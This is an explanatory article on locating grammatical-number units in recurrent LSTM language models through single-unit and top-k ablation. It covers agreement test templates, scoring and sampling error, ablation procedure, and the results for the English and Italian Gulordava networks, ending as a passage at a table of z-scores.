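# Locating grammatical-number units in recurrent language models by single-unit and top-k ablation

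## Subject-verb agreement and the recurrent networks studied

Ablation is a way to find out what part of a neural network does by switching that part off and testing the network again. Researchers have used it on recurrent language models, which read a text one word at a time and predict the next word, to locate the few units that track whether a subject is singular or plural. They first silence each unit alone (single-unit ablation), then silence together the k units whose individual removal did the most damage, increasing k as they go (top-k ablation).

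Take the sentence "the boys near the car greet the guy". English verbs in the present tense agree in number with their subject: the boy greets, the boys greet. Someone who has read only "the boys near the car" and has to supply the verb must go by "boys", four words back, and disregard "car", the word just read. A rule of thumb that matched the verb to the latest noun would produce "greets". Linguists call a noun like "car" an attractor, because it can pull the verb towards its own number, and people fall for it too. In experiments that Bock and Miller published in 1991, speakers who had to complete phrases such as "the key to the cabinets" made many more agreement errors when the second noun differed in number from the first. (Some authors keep the word "attractor" for nouns of the opposite number. The ablation studies also use it for a noun in the same position whose number happens to match.)

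Agreement is easy in most sentences because the subject is usually the last noun before the verb. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) gave a network only the nouns before each verb, in order, and it predicted the verb's number correctly about 95% of the time. High accuracy on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a network can retain a subject's number past a distracting noun, and testing this requires sentences that contain such nouns, called attractors. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) divide the task into parts. The model must detect the subject's number, store it while processing other words, and work out which noun belongs to which verb. Ablating number units mainly tests storage.

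### What an LSTM unit does

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. The models studied here estimate the probability of each next word given all the words before it, then multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the whole sequence. After "the boys near the car", such a model gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, including "greet" and "greets". An experimenter can compare these two probabilities without asking the network any question about grammar.

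A recurrent network reads from left to right and keeps one running list of numbers as its summary of everything it has read. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) describes this summary as a bottleneck, since the network has no access to its own earlier states. Transformers, a later design without recurrence, can consult all earlier positions directly. The bottleneck makes the search for number units feasible because, once the network has read "car", any trace of the plural "boys" must lie in the current values of its units.

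In a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, each unit has a stored value of its own, the cell state C, and an output that it sends to the rest of the network, the hidden state h. Two equations govern them at each word t:

Cₜ = fₜ · Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · C̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(Cₜ)

The letters f, i and o stand for the forget gate, the input gate and the output gate, each a number between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old stored value is kept, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. C̃ₜ is the candidate for storage, a value between −1 and 1 computed from the current word and its context, and the input gate sets how much of it is added to the stored value. The function tanh then squeezes the stored value into the range from −1 to 1, and the output gate sets how much of the result the rest of the network receives.

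The network recomputes its gates at every word. In the simplest version, each gate is σ(W·xₜ + R·hₜ₋₁ + b), where xₜ is the input to the layer, hₜ₋₁ holds the outputs of all the layer's units at the previous word, and W, R and b are learned parameters. The function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because each gate depends on hₜ₋₁, other units can open and close a unit's gates, so silencing one unit can disturb what another stores.

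This example uses made-up numbers to show how a single unit could keep track of the subject's number in "the boys near the car". At "boys", the forget gate is 0, the input gate is 1 and the candidate is −0.9, which stands for plural, so the unit stores −0.9. Over the next three words, "near the car", the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, so the value does not change. The network has to predict the verb right after reading "car", when the output gate opens and the unit outputs tanh(−0.9), about −0.72. If the forget gate were 0.8 for those three words, only about half of the stored value would survive. If the unit instead cleared its cell at "car" and wrote in a candidate of +0.9 for singular, it would have the wrong number at the verb. Such a unit would still work for "the boys greet", but it would harm the prediction whenever an attractor such as "car" came between the subject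 and the verb.

Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) recount in *LSTM* that the first LSTM had only input and output gates, and that later work added the forget gate so that a unit could reset itself. When they removed one component at a time from the standard design and retrained, the forget gate and the squeezing function on the output proved the most critical. Agreement needs a reset because, without one, the number of an old subject would still be in the cell when the next subject arrived, and the new value could only add to it.

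### The Gulordava networks

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues released trained models for English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian with *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). The search for number units began with the English and Italian models. Each model turns the incoming word into a list of 650 numbers, passes it through two layers of 650 LSTM units each, and ends in an output layer with one entry for each of 50,000 words. There are therefore 1,300 units to search, conventionally numbered 1 to 650 in the first layer and 651 to 1,300 in the second. The second layer's outputs feed the word predictions directly.

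For each language, the team took about 90 million words of Wikipedia, used eight parts for training to one for validation, and replaced every word outside the 50,000 most frequent with a single placeholder. They trained the networks only to predict the next word, without labelling subjects or plural nouns. They tried many settings and kept those with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so agreement did not influence the choice of model. Any units that specialise in grammatical number therefore do so because number helps to predict words.

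### From test scores to the inside of the network

In 2016, Linzen and colleagues used agreement to test neural networks, but their main network had an easier task than language modeling. It had just 50 hidden units and was trained on some 121,500 sentence beginnings to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. It erred in 0.83% of new cases, and in 17.6% of those with four attractors, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of network trained as a language model did far worse, with 6.78% errors overall and results below chance on the hardest sentences. A much larger language model from Google, with two layers of 8,192 units, still made 28.5% errors after a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to teach a network agreement, and that it needed direct instruction.

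Later work overturned that conclusion within about two years. Gulordava and colleagues' language model was a fraction of the size of Google's, but it did much better on the 2016 test sentences and came close to the directly supervised network. They attributed the difference to careful tuning but did not establish which choices mattered. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, likewise found that LSTMs learn such dependencies if they have enough capacity.

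Gulordava's team also built a harder test by taking real sentences with at least three words between the agreeing pair and replacing every content word with a random one of the same grammatical form. The new sentences are grammatical but meaningless, so associations between words, such as dogs and barking, do not help predict the verb's number. In Italian, the networks scored 92.1% on the original sentences and 85.5% on the nonsense, compared with 94.5% and 88.4% for native speakers. Of the four languages, English had the lowest scores, at 81.0% and 74.1%, but only 41 original English sentences met the criteria, so each accounts for more than two percentage points.

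The nonsense sentences rule out shortcuts based on meaning, but the networks could still be using other shortcuts instead of syntax. *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (Linzen and Leonard, 2018) compared the errors of networks with those of people. Its networks were trained specifically to choose between singular and plural verbs, so the result may not carry over fully to language models. People made slightly fewer errors when the attractor was inside a relative clause ("the demo tape that promoted the rock singers") than inside a prepositional phrase ("the demo tape from the popular rock singers"). The networks made many more errors with relative clauses, apparently because they relied on a crude heuristic that these clauses are short. The evidence is that moving the clause to the end of the subject phrase, right before the verb, more than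 doubled their error rate.

Another shortcut, which Linzen and Baroni report from work by Kuncoro and others, is relying too heavily on the first noun of the sentence. In the example with the boys and the car, the first noun is the subject, so a network that always copied the first noun's number to the verb would get every sentence of this pattern right without identifying the subject. It would still have to store that number past "car", so the pattern is a fair test of storage even if it is a poor test of syntax. Networks can also do poorly on this pattern. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that the LSTMs Marvin and Linzen tested in 2018 were near perfect when subject and verb were close, but much weaker across a prepositional phrase, as in "the farmer near the parents smiles".

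Scores alone were unlikely to settle this argument, since quite different mechanisms can produce the same scores. In 2016 Linzen's team plotted the activity of all 50 units in their small network and identified one that consistently stored the number of the main subject and another that followed the most recent noun. Such a plot shows that a unit's value varies with number, but not whether the network's prediction depends on that unit. The more popular method, training a separate classifier to read the subject's number off the network's internal values, has the same limitation because, as Linzen and Baroni point out, a network may contain information that it never uses.

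Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, tested which units the English Gulordava network relies on for agreement. They fixed one unit's activation at zero, ran the agreement test again, and repeated this for every unit. If accuracy falls, the intact network was relying on that unit, either directly or through other units it feeds. Two of the 1,300 ablations lowered accuracy markedly, one for singular subjects and one for plural. A follow-up by Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, added joint ablation of the top-ranked units and applied it to 20 Italian networks.

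### Local, sparse and distributed storage

What an experimenter should expect from silencing one unit depends on how the network stores the number. Storage is local if a single unit carries the information, sparse if a small group does, and distributed if it is spread over a large part of the network. (Neuroscientists often mean something a little different by "sparse". The article *sparse coding* defines sparseness as the average fraction of units that are strongly active at any one time. For ablation the relevant count is how many units carry the number, whether or not many others are busy with something else.)

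The test offers two verb forms, so a network with no information about the subject should be right about half the time, unless it is biased toward one form. If number is stored locally, in a single unit, silencing that unit should reduce accuracy on sentences with an attractor to about that level, and silencing any other unit should have almost no effect. If storage is distributed, accuracy in all 1,300 runs should be close to that of the intact network.

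It is uncertain how much removing one unit should harm a network that uses sparse storage. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues expected a drastic drop in performance for both local and sparse storage. But Földiák's *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* lists fault tolerance as none for local codes, high for sparse codes and very high for dense codes, which correspond to distributed storage. By that account, a sparse code should survive the loss of one unit.

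Both can be right, depending on whether the group can compensate for the loss of one unit. Suppose four units each supply a quarter of the evidence that the verb should be plural. If one is silenced, the evidence from the other three may well keep "greet" more probable than "greets" in every sentence. Accuracy depends only on which form is more probable, so it would not change, and a search that silences one unit at a time would miss all four. If one unit supplies most of the evidence, the same search finds it. The main reason for also silencing units together is to find the groups that this search misses.

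The experimenter builds hundreds of sentences like the one about the boys, with subject and attractor in every combination of singular and plural, and records how often the intact network gives the correct verb form the higher probability. The experimenter then repeats the test with each of the 1,300 units silenced, one at a time, and ranks the units by how much accuracy fell. The next step is to silence the top-ranked unit, then the top two together, then the top three, and so on, and plot accuracy against the number silenced. Finally, the experimenter examines the stored values, gates and outgoing weights of the highest-ranked units to check whether they carry the number of the subject as far as the verb.

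## Building the agreement test

To find the units that hold a subject's number, an experimenter needs sentences in which the correct verb form depends on that number and little else. Ordinary text has few such sentences, so in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), Marvin and Linzen generated their test sentences from templates. The ablation studies do the same.

### Templates and conditions

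A template is a fixed sequence of slots with a short list of words for each slot. The nounPP template (PP for prepositional phrase) has slots for a subject, a preposition, an attractor, a verb and an object. One way to fill it is "the boy near the car greets the guy".

Lakretz and colleagues wrote seven templates for the English network and filled them at random from 20 nouns for subjects and objects, 15 verbs, 10 adverbs, 5 prepositions, 10 proper names and 10 location nouns. They chose the words so that no combination would be absurd. They left out sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, because such a clause contains a second verb that must also agree.

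Each sentence then appears in every combination of singular and plural. Templates in which the subject is the only noun before the verb have two conditions, S and P. The nounPP template has four: "the boy near the car greets" (SS), "the boy near the cars greets" (SP), "the boys near the car greet" (PS) and "the boys near the cars greet" (PP). The names are all singular, so namePP has only SS and PS. With 600 sentences in each of 18 conditions, the full set has 10,800 sentences. Testing all of them with each of the 1,300 units silenced takes about 14 million sentence runs. The table gives an example of each task and the intact English network's accuracy in percent.

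| Task | Example | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | the boy greets the guy | S 100 | P 100 |
| Adv | the boy probably greets the guy | S 100 | P 99.6 |
| 2Adv | the boy most probably greets the guy | S 99.9 | P 99.3 |
| CoAdv | the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy | S 98.7 | P 99.3 |
| namePP | the boy near Pat greets the guy | SS 99.3 | PS 68.9 |
| nounPP | the boy near the car greets the guy | SS 99.2, SP 87.2 | PS 92.0, PP 99.0 |
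| nounPPAdv | the boy near the car kindly greets the guy | SS 99.5, SP 91.2 | PS 99.2, PP 99.8 |

For the Italian networks, Lakretz and colleagues used a single template for number, also NounPP, with 20 nouns, 16 verbs and 4 prepositions. An example is "il ragazzo accanto alla donna conosce" ("the boy next to the woman knows"). Italian articles change with number ("il ragazzo", "i ragazzi"), so each noun's number is marked twice, while English "the" never changes. The Italian attractors are also people, and a woman can know someone as well as a boy can. In the English sentence the attractor is a car, which cannot greet anyone, so the meaning may help the network to discount it.

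Readers who want to run the English tasks need not write them again, since the software library that *diagNNose* (2020) describes includes all seven.

### Scoring a sentence

A recurrent network's predictions depend partly on the state of its units before the first word, so the experimenter has to fix that state. For the English tests, the team first ran the network on three arbitrary sentences of ordinary text, then on the test sentence up to the word before the verb. This puts the units in a more typical state than setting them all to zero would. Every test starts from the same text, so differences in the starting text cannot cause differences between scores. The choice of text could still affect the results, which would be easy to check by repeating the test after other opening sentences.

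After processing "the boys near the car", the network computes a raw score z for each of its 50,000 words and converts the scores into probabilities by dividing eᶻ for each word by the sum of eᶻ over all words. The test uses only the probabilities of "greet" (p_correct) and "greets" (p_wrong), so both forms must be in the network's vocabulary.

Accuracy is the proportion of sentences in which p_correct is greater than p_wrong. The Italian study added a second measure, the success probability:

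success probability = p_correct / (p_correct + p_wrong)

The sum over all words cancels because it is the same for both forms, so the success probability equals σ(z_correct − z_wrong), where σ is the sigmoid function used in the LSTM's gates. Accuracy depends only on whether the difference in raw scores is above zero. Suppose silencing a unit reduces this difference from 4 to 1 in every sentence. The success probability falls from 0.98 to 0.73, but accuracy stays at 100%, so an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the unit has no effect.

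Two networks with the same average success probability can also have different error rates. A network that gives the correct form a probability of 0.75 in every sentence averages 0.75 and makes no errors. A network that is certain in every sentence but wrong in a quarter of them has the same average. Neither measure accounts for the other words in the vocabulary. If "greet" has a probability of 0.002 and "greets" 0.001, the network passes with a success probability of 0.67, although it has given 99.7% of the probability to other words.

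With two candidates, chance is 0.5 for accuracy. It is also 0.5 for success probability, because a network that gave both forms equal probability would score 0.5. A preference for one form shifts the baseline within a condition. A network that always favoured the plural would score 0% on SP and 100% on PS without any information about the subject, and would average 50% over the two. The baseline also shifts when the test set is unbalanced. In the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected, 68% of subjects are singular, so always answering "singular" would score 68%.

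### Why the incongruent conditions matter most

A network that matched the verb to the most recent noun would score 100% on the congruent conditions (SS and PP) and 0% on the incongruent ones (SP and PS). A network can therefore score well on the congruent conditions even if it has lost the subject's number, so silencing a unit that stores this number might lower accuracy only in the incongruent conditions.

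The English network's baselines fit this reasoning. It scores about 99% on both congruent nounPP conditions, but 87.2% on SP and 92.0% on PS. Distance alone does not explain the drop, because accuracy is about 99% in the CoAdv task, where three words ("openly and deliberately") also separate subject and verb. Adding an adverb after the attractor even raises accuracy, from 92.0% to 99.2% on PS and from 87.2% to 91.2% on SP, perhaps because the attractor no longer stands right before the verb.

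In practice, the test also needs high baseline accuracy, so that ablation can produce a clear drop. The Italian Gulordava network starts at 98% on SP and 94% on PS, so its accuracy can fall a long way before reaching 50%. In the English namePP task, PS accuracy is only 68.9% before any ablation, which makes a unit's contribution much harder to detect.

### Sampling error

Accuracy on 600 sentences is an estimate of accuracy on all the sentences that the template can produce. The network adds no randomness of its own, since the same words from the same starting state always give the same probabilities. The uncertainty comes from the choice of sentences. For n independent questions and an observed accuracy p, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

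SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 92% accuracy on 600 sentences, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 600) = 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 89.8% to 94.2%.

Suppose that accuracy falls by 2 points, to 90%, when the experimenter silences a unit. If the second test used 600 new sentences, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points, so sampling error alone could easily produce the drop. The main number units cause drops of more than 30 points in some conditions, which are far too large to explain this way. Sampling error is a problem for small effects, which matter when ranking units below the top few.

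Testing the same sentences before and after the ablation gives a much tighter comparison, because the difficulty of the individual sentences cancels out. Say that the ablation turns 14 correct answers into wrong ones and 2 wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy again falls by 2 points, but now only 16 sentences contribute any variation. With b sentences lost and c gained, the standard error of the change is

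SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

which comes to √(16 − 144/600) / 600, or 0.66 points. The drop is now three standard errors from zero instead of 1.2. Even so, an experimenter who applied a 5% significance test to each of 1,300 units should expect about 65 to pass if none had a real effect, so a small effect needs confirmation on new sentences.

Using success probability instead of accuracy can reduce the error further. Miller considers a case where the probabilities of correct answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their variance is 1/12, but rounding each to right or wrong raises it to 1/4. Accuracy involves the same rounding, so in such a case measuring it would take three times as many sentences for the same precision.

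All these formulas assume that the sentences are independent, and a small word pool breaks that assumption. With 15 verbs, each verb appears in about 40 of the 600 sentences, so a verb that the network handles badly produces errors in many of them. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlations within such groups. On one reading-comprehension test, where many questions share a passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Its remedy is to resample each question together with all its paraphrases. An experimenter working with templates can likewise resample verbs or subject nouns, keeping all the sentences that share a word together.

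At least half of the Simple template's 600 sentences repeat an earlier test, because the template has at most 20 × 15 = 300 combinations of subject and verb, and the object comes after the verb and so cannot affect the score. The nounPP template has 15,000 combinations per condition, from 20 subjects, 5 prepositions, 10 attractors and 15 verbs. Testing them all would take only 1,000 runs per condition, because a single run on a phrase such as "the boys near the car" gives the probabilities of all 15 verbs. This would remove the sampling error for that word list, though not the uncertainty about other words.

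### Controlled and natural sentences

The English study also ran its ablations on natural sentences from Linzen's corpus. Silencing unit 776, which carries the number of plural subjects, cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%. For unit 988, its counterpart for singular subjects, the team reported only that the drop was less than 10 points. But on the SP condition of nounPP, silencing 988 cut accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2%. An experimenter who used only the natural sentences would probably have missed this unit.

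Averaging over a mixed test can hide a unit's effect. If sentences like those in the SP condition made up a quarter of the test and the unit had no effect on the rest, the 33-point drop would shrink to about 8 points. If they made up 5%, it would shrink to less than 2. Averaging over the four conditions of a controlled test dilutes the effect in the same way, so each condition needs its own score.

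Dilution is not a full explanation, because unit 776 stood out in the same mixture. The cause might be the particular constructions in the corpus or a default bias towards one number, but the study did not determine which. Hard cases are also far more common in the study's version of the corpus than in ordinary text, because Gulordava and colleagues kept all 1,676 sentences with three or four attractors but only a sample of those with up to two.

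Natural sentences are still worth testing because they contain many more words and constructions than any template. The large drop on them when unit 776 is ablated is good evidence that the unit's role extends beyond the template sentences. Sorting the natural sentences by the grammatical number of the subject and of the attractor before scoring would recover some of the control that templates provide.

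### The risks of templates

Testing agreement on a short list of words can overstate a network's ability. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) replaced the few hand-picked verbs in test templates with a much larger set. On sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, the transformer GPT-2 XL fell from 96% to 76% when scored on 1,265 equally weighted verbs. The models tested did worst on verbs to which they assigned low probability in the context. The size of the effect may differ in LSTMs, but a result from 15 verbs doesn't guarantee that a unit matters equally for rare ones.

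Capitalisation can also change accuracy substantially. In *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, Hao (2020) ran the English Gulordava network on Marvin and Linzen's prepositional-phrase sentences. Accuracy was 65% with everything in lower case and 84% with the first word capitalised. Hao suggests that this is because "The" occurs almost only at the start of sentences in the training text, so it helps to mark the noun after it as a likely subject. Experimenters therefore need to keep capitalisation constant across tests and report it.

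English verb forms may also bias the test toward the plural. "Greets" fits only a third-person singular subject, while "greet" also goes with "I" and "you" and serves as the infinitive. Many plural forms, such as "need" and "experience", are also nouns. A model may therefore give the plural form a high probability for reasons unrelated to the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this is why SP is harder than PS in the English nounPP task. This explanation fits the namePP result less well, because the plural verb is correct in its PS condition, where accuracy is the lowest of all. The team turned to Italian partly because its third-person plural form ("conoscono") differs from the infinitive ("conoscere"). In Italian, PS is harder than SP.

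In English, a stricter scoring rule partly protects against rewarding a network that simply prefers one verb form. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) counts an item as correct only if the model chooses the right form for both the singular and the plural version. A network that always favoured "greet" would score zero, and one that guessed independently each time would score 25% on average.

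All the templates here use one construction, with the subject first, so a unit found this way might still only support the shortcut of matching the verb to the first noun. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a study of how to find the parts of a network responsible for a task, covers a wider range of constructions by using Marvin and Linzen's templates from 14 syntactic groups. It adds up the probabilities of about 1,100 pairs of verb forms. This makes the score less dependent on any one verb, but Linzen and colleagues warned in 2016 that such totals may be more vulnerable to words that can be either nouns or verbs.

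## Ablating one unit at a time

To find number units, the experimenter silences one of the network's 1,300 units, runs the whole agreement test, restores the unit and moves on to the next. In full, the procedure is:

1. Save a copy of the trained weights and switch off dropout.
2. Run every test sentence through the intact network and record the raw scores of the correct and the wrong verb form.
3. Silence unit j at every word, from the start of the opening text to the last word before the verb.
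4. Run every sentence in every condition again, record the same two scores and compute accuracy for each condition.
5. Restore unit j from the saved copy and repeat steps 3 to 5 with the next unit.
6. After the last unit, test the intact network once more. The scores should match those from step 2 exactly.

Dropout is a training technique that randomly sets some values to zero. In the software library PyTorch, it acts on the outputs that one LSTM layer passes to the next. If it stays on during the test, it zeroes random units along with the chosen one. Step 6 guards against failing to restore units, which would leave 100 of them ablated by the hundredth run. Recording scores for every sentence, not only the averages, lets the experimenter compute the success probability and the paired standard error later.

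Two shortcuts save most of the computing time. The first is to score only the two verb forms being compared, rather than all 50,000 words. Scoring every word takes 650 × 50,000 = 32.5 million multiplications, while the two LSTM layers together need about 6.8 million per input word. The second is to compute the first layer's outputs once and reuse them for all 650 second-layer units, since silencing a unit in the second layer doesn't affect the first.

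Unit numbers are easy to get wrong. Unit 776 is the 126th unit of the second layer, but its index is 125 in software that counts from zero. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) lists the English network's two main number units, 776 and 988, as neurons 125 and 337 of the second layer. An off-by-one error would ablate a neighbouring unit that probably has nothing to do with agreement.

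### Two equivalent ways to silence a unit

Lakretz and colleagues (2019) describe their ablation both as fixing a unit's activation at zero and as setting all weights into and out of the unit to zero. Both have the same effect on the rest of the network.

A unit's output hⱼ reaches the rest of the network in only two ways. It feeds the gates and candidates of its own layer at the next word, and the layer above at the current word. For a second-layer unit, the layer above is the output layer that scores the words. Each connection multiplies the output by a weight. For example, the forget gate of unit k receives Rₖⱼ · hⱼ, which is zero if either the weight or the output is zero. The unit's cell state affects the rest of the network only through hⱼ, because it feeds only the unit's own next cell state and its own output.

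Once the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming weights have no effect on any other unit. Zeroing only the incoming weights would not silence the unit, because its gates and candidate also have constant biases b. Suppose these are 0 for the input and output gates, 1 for the forget gate and 0.5 for the candidate. With no input, the gates are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.73, and the candidate is 0.46. The cell state approaches 0.5 × 0.46 / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.86, and the unit's output approaches about 0.35. This output carries no information about the sentence, but it still adds a constant to the input of other units.

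Zeroing a unit's outgoing weights means zeroing two columns. According to *nn_lstm*, a reference page for the R version of the torch library, a layer's recurrent weights form one matrix with four rows per unit (one for each gate and one for the candidate) and one column per unit. With 650 units per layer, the matrix has 2,600 rows and 650 columns, and column j holds the weights from unit j to its own layer. For a second-layer unit, the experimenter zeroes this column and column j of the output layer's weights. For a first-layer unit, the experimenter zeroes this column and column j of the second layer's input weights.

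Both methods can go wrong because LSTM software often processes a whole sentence in one call and returns the outputs for all words at the end. Setting a unit's outputs to zero at that point removes its effect on the layer above, but the unit has already influenced its own layer at every word. To hold the activation at zero throughout the sentence, the experimenter has to run the network one word at a time and set hⱼ to zero before the next word.

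Setting a unit's output weights to zero causes a problem in networks with tied weights, which use the same matrix to turn input words into vectors and to score output words. Zeroing column j of that matrix would also zero the jth number in every input word's vector. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) trained three tied and five untied networks for their study of French, *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*. The Italian Gulordava network has separate matrices, so it doesn't have this problem.

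A simple check is to silence a few units by both methods. The verb scores should agree up to rounding error.

### Resetting the cell or acting at a single word

Silencing a unit removes both its memory and its response to the current word. Resetting its cell state to zero between words removes only the memory. The forget gate then has nothing to keep, so the unit's output becomes

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(iₜ · C̃ₜ)

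Such a unit can still pass on the number of the noun just read. If it stored the plural at "boys", it could help to predict "greet" in "the boys greet", but in "the boys near the car greet" it would have lost the plural before the verb. If silencing a unit harms agreement but resetting its cell does not, the unit's contribution probably doesn't depend on its own memory. However, resetting the cell after the update but before the unit computes its output gives tanh(0) = 0, which is the same as silencing the unit.

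Silencing the output at a single word is weaker still. The idealised unit from the example with the boys and the car stores −0.9 at "boys" and holds it up to the verb. If only its output is set to zero at "near", the −0.9 stays in the cell, and the unit can output it again at the next word. Setting the cell itself to zero at "near" would erase the number for good. Setting it to zero before "boys" would have no effect, because nothing has been stored yet. Resetting the cell at different words can therefore show when a unit holds the number.

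*Under the Hood* also intervenes at one word, but to improve the network's memory. The experimenters paused the English network after the subject and used trained classifiers to predict the verb's number from the network's hidden and cell states. They nudged these states towards the correct answer and let the network process the rest of the sentence normally. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on Gulordava and colleagues' original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. A small change at the subject can therefore affect the network's prediction of the verb several words later.

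As Lu and colleagues point out, single-unit ablation clears a unit for all time steps, so it can't show whether a drop in accuracy comes from a failure to register the subject's number, to keep it or to pass it on at the verb. This is an advantage in a first search, because the experimenter doesn't have to guess at which word a unit matters.

### Two units stand out in the English network

When Lakretz and colleagues ran this search on the English network, units 776 and 988 had by far the clearest effects. The table lists every controlled condition in which silencing either unit lowered accuracy by 10 points or more. All figures are percentages, and a dash marks a smaller change.

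| Task and condition | Intact | 776 silenced | 988 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAdv, S | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| nounPP, SP | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| nounPPAdv, SP | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| CoAdv, P | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| namePP, PS | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| nounPP, PS | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| nounPP, PP | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| nounPPAdv, PS | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

Each unit matters for only one grammatical number. Silencing unit 776 never lowered accuracy by 10 points or more in the nine conditions with a singular subject, and the same was true of unit 988 in the nine with a plural subject. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit. The largest drop was 44 points, when silencing unit 776 brought accuracy in the PS condition of nounPP to near chance.

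No single ablation impaired the three easiest tasks (Simple, Adv and 2Adv), which have at most two adverbs between subject and verb. Other units evidently supply the number over such short distances. CoAdv also has no second noun to mislead the network, but ablating unit 988 lowered accuracy by 17 points and ablating unit 776 lowered it by 20. Three words between subject and verb are apparently enough to make the network depend partly on these units.

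Ablating unit 776 also lowers accuracy in the PP condition of nounPP, from 99.0% to 78.3%. This loss is harder to explain, because both nouns are plural and copying the attractor's number would still give the right verb. Ablating the singular unit has no comparable effect in the SS condition. Perhaps setting unit 776's output to zero itself favours the singular, in which case the loss would depend on the replacement value.

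Lakretz and colleagues report that these were the only two units whose removal consistently brought accuracy to around chance in the incongruent conditions. This description fits nounPP well but is less accurate for the other tasks. In the PS condition of nounPPAdv, the network still gets 63.7% right without unit 776, about seven standard errors above 50% on 600 sentences. In namePP it gets only 39.9% right, so it chooses the wrong, singular verb in most sentences. The published results leave out the accuracy figures for the other 1,298 units, so we can't tell how far the third most important unit lay behind these two.

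### A check with a different method

Lu and colleagues found the same two units in the same network without silencing any. They averaged the word vectors of a noun's singular and plural forms to make a version without number, then moved gradually from this midpoint to the real noun. They used gradients along this path to trace how much of the change in the verb scores passed through each second-layer unit. Units 776 and 988 consistently carried the largest shares.

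In Lu and colleagues' analysis, unlike in ablation, both units matter for both singular and plural subjects, in the Simple task as well as the longer ones. On average, each unit outranked at least 97% of the other units in the layer in every condition tested. Lu and colleagues suggest that ablation missed this because the network may not represent "no number" as zero.

Different measures may also explain part of the disagreement. Lu and colleagues measured contributions to the difference between the two verb scores, and a unit can contribute to that difference without affecting accuracy. A unit's rank also doesn't show how large its contribution is. The ablation result for Simple is best read as showing that the network can do without either unit there, though it may normally use them.

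### The Italian networks have no single point of failure

Lakretz and colleagues repeated the search on the Italian Gulordava network in their 2020 study. Unit 815, in the second layer, had the largest effect in both incongruent conditions. Silencing it lowered accuracy from 0.98 to 0.95 on SP and from 0.94 to 0.75 on PS. Unlike the two English units, it encodes both numbers, with a negative cell state for singular and a positive one for plural.

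Units 860, 1119 and 782, in that order, also had clear effects on PS. On SP, only units 815 and 1119 did. The team repeated the analysis with success probability instead of accuracy, and again two units stood out on SP and four on PS. The short list therefore doesn't depend on accuracy's all-or-nothing scoring.

The team then trained 19 more Italian networks, changing only the random starting weights, and silenced each of their units in turn. Every network had at least one unit with an exceptionally large effect compared with the rest, in both SP and PS. Silencing one unit had reduced accuracy to chance in English, but it didn't in any of the 20 Italian networks. Each network may track number with a few units together, or mostly with one unit whose loss many others partly make up for. Silencing units one at a time can't distinguish these possibilities, so the team went on to silence the top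 units together.

### Deciding which units count

The English study treated a drop of more than 10 percentage points as notable, while the Italian study flagged units with a z-score below −3. The z-score compares the effect of silencing one unit with the effects of silencing all the others:

zⱼ = (dⱼ − m) / s

Here dⱼ is the change in accuracy when unit j is silent, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all 1,300 changes. These two rules can give very different results. Silencing unit 815 lowers accuracy by only 3 points on SP and by 19 points on PS, yet its z-score is slightly more extreme on SP (−30.1) than on PS (−27.1).

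The reason is the spread s, which can be estimated from the published figures. Most units have almost no effect, so the mean is close to zero and s is roughly the drop divided by the size of the z-score. That gives 3/30.1, or about 0.1 points, for SP and 19/27.1, or about 0.7 points, for PS. Because the published accuracies are rounded, the SP figure could be from about 0.07 to 0.13. Multiplying the other z-scores by these spreads gives approximate drops for the remaining units.

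| Condition | Unit | z-score | Drop in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 815 | −30.1 | 3 |
| SP | 1119 | −6.8 | about 0.7 |
| PS | 815 | −27.1 | 19 |
| PS | 860 | −18.0 | about 13 |
| PS | 1119 | −7.9 | about 5.5 |
| PS | 782 | −7.4 | about 5 |

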